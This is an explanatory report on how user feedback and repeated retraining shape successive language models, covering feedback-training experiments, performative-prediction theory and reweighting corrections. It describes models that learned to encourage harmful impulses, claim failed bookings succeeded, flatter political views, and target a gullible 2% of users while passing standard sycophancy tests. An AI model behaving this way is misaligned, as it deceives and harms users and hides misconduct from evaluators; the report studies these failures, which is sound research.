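The year before OpenAI's update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied users of this kind, played by language models. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards. In each round, the model talked with the simulated users, who rated its replies. The researchers then trained it on the replies with especially high or low ratings and started another round with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply, without a second reply to the same prompt.

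| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

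Before this training, the model rarely behaved badly except in some of the advice conversations and, more mildly, when agreeing with users about politics. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour emerged in all four settings. Because a model's replies vary at random, some were slightly more indulgent than usual. Users rewarded those replies, so training made them more common in the next round's log.

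The researchers had designed most of these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how often real users would do the same. They therefore reran the therapy setting with mostly independent users who gave sensible feedback and a minority who were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful impulses while advising everyone else properly. It identified them from background information about each user, and the effect persisted when this information did not describe them as gullible.

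Such targeting is easy to miss in average results. If a model misbehaves in every conversation with 2% of its users, about two replies in a random sample of 100 will be bad. The model that had learned to target this minority scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies, one of which was to mix safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so those scores could have falsely reassured a developer.

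The other remedy was to use a second language model, the judge, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model began to talk people out of making them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge flagged most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

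These rounds resemble successive releases, since each model learned from reactions to the one before. But the simulated users were reset each time, so no model could change the users the next one met or drive any away. The starting model also seems to have mattered less than the feedback. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), developed the same kinds of behaviour. If different predecessors lead to much the same successor, the feedback has changed the model, but little of that change is inherited from its predecessor.

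### Reliable and unreliable feedback

Repeatedly training a model on its own replies can improve it considerably if the feedback tracks success accurately. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 4B, a small open model, 1,000 tasks in each of three kinds of planning puzzle. A program checked its answers. The researchers kept the shortest correct plan for each task and trained the next generation on these plans, including those from earlier generations.

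After five generations, the model solved 196% more tasks in two of the puzzles and 401% more in the third. Selection accounted for most of the gain. In Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the average number of solved tasks rose from 52 to 154 with selection, but only to 79 when the researchers kept the failures. The selected training set for the fifth generation contained 356 solutions, compared with 4,017 in the unselected one.

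Corrêa and colleagues also proved that this kind of imitation is a form of reinforcement learning. Let *R* be 1 if someone keeps reply *y* to prompt *x* and 0 if they discard it, and let π(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the model gives that reply. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model in the direction of

average of *R* × (gradient of log π(*y* | *x*)),

where the gradient is the change to the model that most increases the reply's probability. Every discarded reply has *R* = 0 and drops out. What remains is the direction that a developer would get by training the model to imitate the kept replies. For replies that an earlier model wrote, the equivalence also requires weights that reflect how likely each model was to write them.

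Users can therefore create a reward that no developer designed. People are more likely to publish a chatbot's answer if it pleased them, and developers train later models on text from the web. Corrêa and colleagues note that the training data for GPT-3.5 included text that people had made with GPT-3 and shared online. Later models can inherit influence by imitating such text, even if a company never uses its own logs. Planning ability did pass between generations in the experiment, because the fifth generation learned partly from plans that its predecessors had found. But a program selected those plans, so the experiment could not show whether a model can change the preferences of people who select its outputs.

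Real users are less reliable judges. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real chatbot conversations. They tested whether models improve when trained on what users asked for, such as a clarification, as well as on whether users were pleased. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. A successor that learns little from noisy reactions will also inherit little through them, unless many users err in the same direction.

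Politeness is one such error, and *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tracked its effects in 127 simulated runs. In each run, a small Qwen3 model attempted 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Most of the runs were in a simulated online shop, where the untrained model scored 13 out of 100, mainly because it seldom completed a purchase. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there.

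Kongsilp then replaced that judge with a separate model that was given only the user's request and reaction. One version scored polite goodbyes as approval. A shopper who wanted loafers got nothing, thanked the assistant for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction its top score. Three of the five runs with this judge had collapsed to scores between 0 and 3 by the next day and never recovered.

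A stricter version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached by training on the true outcome. By day 60, those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most a tenth of their training examples were failures. The cause is unknown. These runs had only about two examples a day to learn from, compared with about 20 for the runs that used the true outcome.

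Results were worse in a customer-service test where the simulated customers couldn't see the company's database. Many sincerely thanked the assistant for work it had not done, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. After training on the accepted conversations, the larger of the two models completed 4% of the test tasks, down from 23%. Training on true outcomes also lowered its score, to 13%, probably because most of its successes came from one type of task, so bad feedback was not the only problem. Still, the test shows why the argument about bug reports in Cursor doesn't apply to every product.

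The shop experiment is also some of the best evidence that an early log can have lasting effects. In seven of the 20 runs that relied on users' reactions, the model learned from a failed attempt on the first night. Six of those seven ended the two weeks with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and scored 6, and the remaining 12 scored 28 or higher. All 20 runs began with the same model, so a few unlucky examples seem to have determined the outcome nearly two weeks and many updates later. Once a model stops buying, it has no successes to learn from, and each new log reinforces the failure. However, Kongsilp did not assign the bad examples at random. The models also had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the effect could be much weaker in a large model that learns from millions of conversations.

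### Looking for a feedback loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of inheritance among real users. They theorized that chatbots learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and learn them again, until opinions become less varied. They explored this theory with a mathematical model and simulations, and tested it on 837,989 WildChat conversations, which 167,062 people had over about a year through a website offering access to ChatGPT's models. If the theory is right, users' messages should become less varied after the site switches to a newer model trained on more recent human data.

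The researchers first removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated use. A language model listed the concepts in each of the rest, and a clustering program arranged these concepts in a tree, with specific ideas at the ends of the branches. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion. To measure variety, the researchers took pairs of concepts at random and found the smallest branch that contained both. If the tree has *N* concepts and that branch has *n*, the measure is

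diversity = 1 − log(average of *N*/*n*) / log *N*

If the concepts are all identical, every branch has one member and diversity is 0. If they are unrelated, only the whole tree contains both members of a pair, and diversity is 1.

The researchers then used a regression kink design to compare the trend in diversity before and after each switch. They fitted one curve up to the switch and another after it, and tested whether the slope changed abruptly where the curves met. Most other influences on users, such as the gradual spread of chatbots, should not abruptly change the slope of the trend on that day. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4. For the later GPT-3.5 switch, the result depended on how the researchers measured diversity.

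Over the whole period, moral, political and religious concepts became less varied in conversations with GPT-4 but more varied in those with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but say this would not fully explain the difference. A general narrowing of users' ideas should have appeared with both models.

Changes in who used the site could also produce a kink, so the researchers separately analyzed the most active 1% of users. They estimated how each person's diversity changed with the number of previous switches, controlling for time, language and other factors. They used six measures, each covering 181 to 272 people. All six estimates were negative, but only two were statistically significant (p = 0.030 and 0.035). The main measure had a p-value of 0.07.

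The fact that all six results are negative is weaker evidence than it seems, because the measures overlap and come from many of the same conversations. With six tests, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008, and none of the estimates has a p-value close to that.

Even a clear result would not have demonstrated inheritance. At a switch, users may have changed what they asked for because the new model behaved differently, perhaps by giving longer replies or writing better code. The same kink could therefore have appeared even if OpenAI had trained the new model without user data. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, which reached its models through the API. They assume instead that WildChat resembles ChatGPT use in general. That is plausible, but they did not observe a new model learning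 from the old model's users.

To separate the two explanations, a company could train two versions of a new model, one with recent user data and one without, and assign users to them at random on the same day. Both groups would switch models, so any difference between them would come from the data.

### A verbal habit that passed between models

The best-documented case of a trait passing from one commercial model to the next is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies, and later models used it even more. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

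A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had favoured metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy personality as in replies with it. Developers then reused some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

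GPT-5.5 seems to have inherited the habit through imitation. However, its training began before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may also have shaped it directly. User feedback did not start the habit, and the reused replies came from training runs rather than conversations with the public. Replies from a deployment log could still pass on a habit in the same way, because fine-tuning works the same wherever the text comes from.

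OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. A slight tendency to agree with users would be much harder to filter out, because there is no single word to search for and many agreeable replies are correct.

### The return of GPT-4o

A predecessor can also affect its successor without contributing any training data. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company brought it back for paying subscribers. About a week after the launch, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, citing feedback that it felt too formal. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, it said this feedback had also shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

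In this case, the old model influenced the new one through product decisions. People compared the new model with the one they were used to, and OpenAI's staff responded to the complaints. Correcting the log statistically would not have prevented this, because the pressure came from public protest and the risk of losing subscribers.

How much of this counts as inherited influence depends on why people complained. They may have grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, in which case they might have found GPT-5 too chatty if its predecessor had been more reserved. Or most people may prefer a warm chatbot whatever they used before, and would have asked for more warmth anyway. We can't tell from the protest which explanation is right, because everyone protesting had used GPT-4o. Complaints also come mainly from people with strong feelings, so OpenAI may have adjusted GPT-5 to suit a committed minority.

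### Evidence of change and evidence of inheritance

Meta's Love-reaction experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback training changes a model, because it used real users, random assignment and versions that differed only in the weight given to users' reactions. The GPT-4o update and Cursor's exploits suggest that such changes can surprise even the developer. All of these results are consistent with every predecessor having left the same log.

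The evidence that influence passes from one generation of models to the next is weaker. In Kongsilp's experiments, early errors persisted through many updates, but the models were small and the users were simulated. The habit of mentioning goblins spread through successive commercial models, but it began with a reward that OpenAI had designed. GPT-4o's users did affect its successors, but nobody knows what those users would have wanted if they had used a different model first.

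A company that runs A/B tests could measure inheritance directly by training one successor on the logs from each of the two models tested, with the same starting model and method, and comparing how the successors behave. Repeating the training several times would show how much successors differ by chance, and any further difference would come from the predecessors. Meta's tests usually gave each model 10% of traffic for a week, which might be enough to detect influence through the choice and wording of replies. Detecting influence through changes in users' tastes would probably require a test that ran for months.

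## Does repeated retraining amplify the influence or wash it out?

A habit can take many generations to remove, even when users' feedback works against it. In the invented advice case, the predecessor replies agreeably 90% of the time, and users approve of 60% of its agreeable replies and 70% of its candid ones. The odds of an agreeable reply therefore start at 9 to 1. If each successor imitates only the approved replies in the previous model's log, and users' tastes never change, the odds fall to 6/7 of their previous value in each generation, because users approve of agreeable replies slightly less often than candid ones.

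| Generation | Odds of an agreeable reply | Share of agreeable replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the predecessor) | 9.0 | 90% |
| 1 | 7.7 | 89% |
| 5 | 4.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 15 | 0.9 | 47% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 8% |

Users preferred candour all along, but most replies remain agreeable until generation 15. Meta's series of AI characters has only 15 versions.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that if people select a model's outputs according to a fixed reward, repeated training on their selections maximises the average reward. In the advice case, the model eventually gives only candid replies, although users also approve of most of the agreeable ones.

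This outcome depends on users' preferences staying fixed. If using the model lowered approval of candid replies from 70% to 55%, the odds of an agreeable reply would rise by about 9% per generation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) points out that earlier theories treated preferences as unaffected by the model. It studies a loop in which a model's outputs change users' preferences, which then determine what the next model learns from.

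### Predictions that change their own outcomes

The mathematics of such loops comes largely from work on prediction. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. A performative effect is a deployed model's effect on the data that developers later collect to train or test it.

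Suppose an event would happen 60% of the time if nobody predicted it, and each percentage point a prediction is above 50% raises the event's frequency by 0.3 points. A model trained on the original data predicts 60%. That prediction raises the frequency to 63%, so the next model predicts 63%, which raises the frequency to 63.9%. Retraining settles at about 64.3%, where the prediction matches the frequency. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it.

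A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In this example, a prediction of 75% would give the lowest average squared error, even though the event would then happen only 67.5% of the time. The exaggerated prediction moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A developer who judges a model only by its accuracy on its own users could therefore prefer one that influences them more.

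Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. They measure sensitivity by ε, the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. In the example above, ε is 0.3. The limit on ε depends on how developers measure error, and it is 1 for the simplest squared-error problems. If ε exceeds the limit, retraining may never settle. For example, if drivers avoid any road that a model expects to be busy, each new model may predict the opposite of the last.

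### How much of the first model survives

Perdomo's theory applies mainly when models have little influence on their data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when they have a lot. He divides the average outcome into two parts:

average outcome = α × stable signal + β × current model's prediction

The stable signal is the part of people's reactions that doesn't depend on which model the company deployed. On a video site, it might come from a video's quality. The site's prediction of how long people will watch also affects how long they actually watch, because the site gives more prominence to videos with high predictions. The numbers α and β give the strengths of these two influences.

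A model that minimises squared error learns the average outcome, so retraining follows the rule

next model = α × stable signal + β × current model

Applying the rule *t* times gives

model *t* = α × (1 + β + β² + … + β^(t−1)) × stable signal + β^t × first model

If β is between 0 and 1, the sum in brackets approaches 1/(1 − β), while β^t shrinks towards zero. Retraining therefore amplifies the stable signal and washes out the first model's influence. Two companies with the same users but different first models would end up with the same model, though that model might exaggerate what users wanted.

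| β | Eventual amplification of the stable signal | First model's effect left after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | 20% | 0.03% | Almost none |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 times | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 1 | No limit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on how a platform ranks its items and 10% on their quality. He concludes that even then, repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality. But the first model's effect takes 22 generations to fall to a tenth of its original size, which is 11 years at two releases a year.

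If people tire of what a model gives them, β is negative. The first model's effect then changes sign with each generation as it shrinks, because every successor overcorrects. Warmth may work like this, since ratings of warm chatbots fell over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

In the advice case, β is exactly 1, so each successor copies all of its predecessor's leaning and adds a small, constant push from users. Hardt's rule also covers this yes-or-no feedback if the model's prediction is the logarithm of the odds of an agreeable reply. When successors imitate approved replies, this logarithm falls by about 0.15 in each generation. A model that began with equal numbers of agreeable and candid replies would be down to 9% agreeable by generation 15, compared with 47% for one that began at 90%. Both shares approach zero, so the difference in behaviour fades, but the second model's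 odds of an agreeable reply remain nine times the first's.

When β is above 1, the first model's effect grows as fast as the stable signal and never becomes negligible beside it. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty added during training, in this case on large predictions. With a penalty of strength δ, the rule becomes

next model = (α × stable signal + β × current model) / (1 + δ)

For positive β, this converges whenever β is less than 1 + δ. If β is 1.5 and δ is 1, the first model's effect shrinks by a quarter each generation. When only the ranking of options matters, developers can instead rescale every model to the same overall size. This prevents the model's influence from growing, so the stable signal eventually determines the ranking no matter how strong the feedback is, as long as β is the same for every option.

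Reinforcement learning for chat models often penalises a model for moving too far from the one it started as. If that starting model is the predecessor, the penalty makes the predecessor's influence fade more slowly. Suppose β is 0.5 and the penalty counts as much as the prediction error. The first model's effect then shrinks by a quarter each generation instead of by half, so 24% of it remains after five generations instead of 3%.

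### Estimating β from successive models

Hardt shows that three successive models are enough to estimate β. Suppose their predictions for some item are 0, 1 and 1.5. The first change is 1 and the second is 0.5, so without a penalty β is 0.5 divided by 1, or 0.5. Further changes would be 0.25, 0.125 and so on, so the prediction would settle at 2. A developer could set it to 2 immediately, without more rounds of retraining.

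The estimate fails if anything else changes between rounds. Suppose the stable part of people's reactions rises from 1 to 1.2 before the third model, perhaps because of something in the news. The third prediction is then 1.7, and the same calculation gives a β of 0.7 and a final value of 3.3, when the correct values are 0.5 and 2.4. AI companies usually change their training methods, other data and model size between releases, so applying the method to past chatbots would give misleading results.

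Random errors also affect retraining, because each log is only a sample of what users might have done. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (Kabra and Patel, 2024) shows that if every round uses the same amount of data, retraining keeps fluctuating around the stable model. Feedback magnifies these fluctuations. In the paper's simplest example, when each model passes on 90% of its effect, the long-run squared error is about five times what a single log would cause. One successor might therefore flatter users more than another because of a chance run of ratings several generations earlier.

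Kabra and Patel can remove this random error by penalising changes between successive models more and more heavily. But the penalty also preserves more of the predecessor, so developers may have to accept either more of its influence or more random error.

### When feedback reverses a ranking

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking of options by their stable signals, even if it exaggerates the differences. This holds if β is the same for every option, but his equations allow β to vary between options, and then the ranking can reverse.

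Suppose α is 1, and the stable signal is 1 for candid replies and 0.8 for agreeable ones. Without the model's influence, users would prefer candid replies. But suppose users also come to like agreeable replies more as the model favours them, so that β is 0.5 for agreeable replies and 0.2 for candid ones.

| Generation | Score for candid replies | Score for agreeable replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
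| 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Eventually | 1.25 | 1.60 |

The scores are equal in the second generation, and agreeable replies score higher from then on. The first model in this example had no preference, but any other first model would have led to the same final scores. Retraining can therefore wash out the first model's influence without giving users what they originally wanted. Comparing the successors of two different predecessors wouldn't reveal the problem, because both would eventually favour agreement.

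Equal values of β seem unlikely for chatbots. In the trials by Kirk, Ibrahim and their colleagues, warmth lost some of its appeal over time but sycophancy did not. Neither trial measured β, however.

### Mixing fresh text with model-written text

The same rule describes models that learn from text. Suppose a share λ of each training set comes from the current model and the rest from a fresh source that never changes. If the next model reproduces this mixture exactly, the difference between the model and the fresh source shrinks to λ times its previous size. With 10% fresh text, 90% of the difference remains after one generation and about 10% after 22.

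Hardt proves that the first model's effect eventually disappears even if the fresh share of the training data shrinks with each generation, as long as the shares from all generations add up to infinity. This happens when the fresh share falls from a half to a third to a quarter and so on. If the share instead halves each time, from a half to a quarter to an eighth, about 29% of the effect remains forever.

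Keeping old data slows forgetting much more. Suppose a developer adds the same amount of text in every generation, 10% of it fresh, and trains each model on everything collected so far. If the original collection was as large as one addition, 76% of the first model's difference from the fresh source remains after 22 generations, compared with 10% if the developer discards old text. From then on, each tenfold reduction takes about ten billion times as many generations as the last, or 100 times as many if half of each addition is fresh. Meta's practice of rebuilding its training conversations from recent traffic therefore speeds up forgetting as well as keeping the conversations up to date.

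For these results to apply, "fresh" data must be independent of the model, and recent messages may not be if users have picked up the model's phrasing. Counting all human-written text as fresh would overestimate how quickly the model's influence fades in a successor.

Models may also fail to reproduce their training data accurately. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives the example of photos of women in healthcare, two-thirds labelled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". If nothing in a photo reveals the woman's job, a model that always picks the most likely label will label every photo "nurse". Adding an equal number of photos labelled by this model to the original set raises the share labelled "nurse" from 67% to 83%. A model that chose labels at random in the original proportions would keep the share at 67%.

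They prove a limit on this growth. Let *m* be the number of new human-labelled examples in each round and *k* the number labelled by the model. If each model exaggerates the bias in its training data by at most δ, which here measures error rather than a penalty, the total exaggeration is never more than

δ × (m + k) / m

When the model supplies 80% of new labels, the human data limits the total error to five times δ but does not remove it. This is the same amplification as in Hardt's rule with a β of 0.8, but here it applies to an error that every new model repeats.

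The experiments in *Data Feedback Loops* show how much δ matters. When half of the images showed dogs, the share that the model labelled as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over 90 rounds, even with 80% of new labels coming from the model. In photos of activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, that share was 97% when 80% of new labels came from the model, and 95% when half did.

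The researchers also trained GPT-2, an early language model, on its own completions of sentences. They used the number of quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model chose words at random according to their probabilities, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7.

Chatbots usually sample their words at random from learned probabilities, which should limit this kind of growth. But many developers then select the highest-scoring replies for training, as Meta did, which is closer to always picking the top answer. A small preference in the reward model could therefore become much larger in the next model, even if the chatbot's sampling doesn't amplify it.

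### Users who remember earlier models

In Hardt's basic rule, users' reactions depend only on the stable signal and the current model, so the rule doesn't represent users' memories separately. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets people's behaviour depend on its previous state as well, which is closer to user shift.

Memory can make feedback much stronger. In one of their examples, people's next state is 1 + ε × their previous state + ε × the current model, and each new model matches the latest state. An earlier model can then affect the next state both through people's memory and through the model trained on their behaviour. Retraining converges when ε is below 1 without memory, but only when ε is below 0.5 with it. At an ε of 0.4, retraining settles at 1.67 without memory and at 5 with it. At 0.6, it settles at 2.5 without memory but grows without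 limit with it.

Memory can also delay the endpoint without changing it. In another of their examples, people move only part of the way towards their eventual response to each model. If they move a fifth of the way per generation and β is 0.5, the first model's effect shrinks by 10% per generation instead of 50%, so 59% of it remains after five generations instead of 3%. A predecessor's influence can therefore last a long time when users change slowly, even if feedback is weak.

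One response is to keep a model in place until its users have stopped adapting to it, and then train the next. Brown and colleagues tested this in a simulation of loan applicants who learned about changes in a bank's rules at different speeds. Waiting often reduced the number of retraining rounds, but it always took longer overall.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to data that can depend on every model a company has deployed. It counts a sequence of models as stable if no single fixed model would have had lower error on the data that the sequence produced. Stability in this sense does not rule out lasting influence from the first model. Two companies could each have a stable sequence while their users want different things.

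### How a group can lock in a mistake

Qiu and colleagues, who looked for signs of a feedback loop in WildChat, also developed a mathematical model in which early errors never disappear. In the model, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate the same quantity. At each step, each person takes a new, imperfect measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI then combines everyone's estimates and reports the result to them.

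The people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinions. They count the same evidence again in every round and become more confident each time. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. One unit of the AI's confidence adds λ₂ to each person's confidence, and the AI then gets back

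(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is at most 1, the group is certain to reach the truth in the long run. If it is greater than 1, the chance of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1.

New measurements add to the group's confidence at a steady rate, but above the threshold, the confidence that comes from repetition grows exponentially. Each new measurement therefore counts for less, and the group settles on an estimate that depends mostly on its earliest evidence.

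The theorem shows only that the final estimate will not be exactly right. The error could still be small, since the independent mistakes of 100 people largely cancel out. A large user base does not guarantee lock-in either. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so a private discussion with five friends may sway someone more than a poll of five million. The result is more worrying when the early errors are all in the same direction, as they might be if everyone had used the same predecessor.

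The researchers also simulated the process with 100 people and an authority, all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four subjects, including population decline and the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's views, and each person read the summary and updated their own. Another model placed the opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, the groups had converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four subjects.

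Simple averaging would have kept a group near its starting average. In the Ginsburg debate, that average was about 0.5 and the group ended near 0.9, so the language model itself probably shifted the group's opinions. The simulated people also saw only summaries of one another's opinions, never new evidence. The simulation shows what can happen without a stable signal, but not how much outside evidence would prevent it.

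### Getting stuck on a familiar kind of reply

Even stable user tastes don't help if the log contains no evidence of them. In the advice case, the predecessor never asks people what they are hoping for, so successors that only imitate the log will never learn to ask, even if users would approve of such replies 80% of the time.

In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues model retraining when users adapt to the AI and their prompts do not fully reveal what they want. The AI retrains "greedily", learning from its existing data without deliberately trying alternatives. In every version of the problem studied, the system has some chance of settling on an inferior outcome, even though users and the AI have the same goal. In some versions, retraining also leaves the system worse off than when it started.

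Chance can create the same trap when good replies are possible but rare, and this seems to have happened to some of Kongsilp's simulated shopping assistants. Shoppers still wanted shoes, so the stable signal still existed, but assistants that had stopped buying no longer did anything that would reveal it.

### Whether a stable signal survives

These theories disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different assumptions about the stable signal. Hardt assumes that it enters every generation with the same weight, so it eventually outweighs the first model's influence. In the lock-in theorem, the signal continues but repetition outweighs it. The simulation has no such signal, and under greedy retraining the signal may never reach the log.

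A simple example shows the effect of a model changing its users' tastes. Tastes and models are both placed on a scale from 0 (complete candour) to 1 (complete agreement). Users start at 0 and the predecessor is at 1. Using the predecessor moves users 20% of the way towards it, to 0.2. The developer then trains a successor to match its users exactly, so the successor is also at 0.2.

The successor now suits its users, so neither will shift any further, and every later model will also be at 0.2. Retraining has removed 80% of the predecessor's leaning and made the other 20% permanent. A predecessor at 0.5 would have left everyone at 0.1. The feedback in each log would be accurate and the users satisfied, so the developer would see no sign that anything was wrong.

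Suppose that in each later generation users also drift 5% of the way back to their original taste before the next successor matches them. Users and model move together from 0.2 to 0.19, then to about 0.18, and are just below 0.1 after 14 generations. This is Hardt's rule with a β of 0.95 and the original taste as the stable signal. Even a weak pull toward that taste changes the long-run result, though the change could take many years.

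The influence grows if each successor exaggerates what its users want. If the model is twice as far from 0 as its users, users at 0.2 get a model at 0.4 and move to 0.24. Their taste for agreement grows by 20% per generation, or by 14% if they also drift back by 5%, until the model reaches the end of the scale. The photo-labelling model that turned 70% into 90% shows that such exaggeration can happen with labels, but the same may not hold for tastes.

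Users can supply a stable signal by making an effort to say what they want. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models people who either accept an AI's default output or work to bring it closer to their own preferences, with later versions learning from the results. Users who accept the default pull later versions towards it. Making the effort helps to preserve variety, but in simulations the resulting outputs also form new clusters that attract other users' outputs.

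A company can add its own signal by filtering the data. *The Alignment Game*, by Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, includes the model owner's filtering in the selection process. If the developer in the advice case randomly discarded half of the approved agreeable replies, candid replies would be in the majority by the third generation instead of the fifteenth. The result would then depend on the developer's judgement as well as users' preferences.

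New users can have the same effect as existing users returning to their original tastes. If 5% of users leave in each generation and people with the original taste replace them, the average taste moves 5% of the way back. But newcomers may have spent years with another company's chatbot or picked up habits from friends who use this one, in which case their feedback would not be independent of earlier models.

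## How does a model's choice of replies bias its log, and how is that corrected?

When each successor imitated its predecessor's approved replies, the invented advice model stayed mostly agreeable until the fifteenth generation, although users preferred candour all along. Exposure bias caused the delay, because each log held few candid replies to imitate. Developers can correct for this bias if they know how likely the predecessor was to give each reply. Most of the methods for doing this come from research on recommender systems, which pick films, products or news stories for people and learn from their responses.

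### What exposure bias means

In research on text generation, the phrase refers to a different problem, unrelated to users' feedback. A language model trains on existing text but continues from its own words when it generates a reply, so an early mistake can lead to more.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) reviewed more than 180 papers for *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* and found that recommender researchers don't use their terms consistently either. Chen and colleagues distinguish exposure bias from selection bias, which arises because people choose what to rate. People tend to rate things they like, and are more likely to rate things they find especially good or bad.

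Both biases can make a model's predictions wrong even when it fits its data perfectly. Zhu, Ma and Li (2023), in *Causal Inference in Recommender Systems*, give the example of two horror fans and two romance fans who rate only films of the kind they love. Every rating in the log is a five, so a model that predicts five for every person and film matches the log exactly, but it will recommend romances to people who hate them. The developer needs to know how people would rate any film the system might show them, but the log contains only their ratings of films they saw. Medical researchers face the same problem if doctors give a new drug mainly to their healthiest patients.

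### Dividing by the propensity

Reweighting, or inverse propensity scoring, divides each logged reaction by its propensity, the probability that the predecessor would give that reply. If an approval counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the estimate for one kind of reply is

estimated approval rate = (1 / number of conversations) × sum of (approval / propensity)

The sum covers the conversations in which the model gave that kind of reply, but the division is by all conversations in the log. For the 1,000 requests for advice, the calculation is:

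| Type of reply | Approvals in the log | Propensity | Reweighted approvals | Estimated approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 540 | 0.9 | 600 | 60% |
| Candid | 70 | 0.1 | 700 | 70% |

Reweighting reverses the order of the raw totals and recovers the true approval rates.

The proof that this works takes only a few lines. Consider a user who would approve of a candid reply. With probability *p*, the model gives one and the conversation adds 1/*p* to the sum. Otherwise it adds nothing. Its average contribution is

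p × (1/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 1

This is what the conversation would have added if the model had always been candid. A user who would not approve adds nothing in either case. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many possible logs, although it may be too high or too low for any single log.

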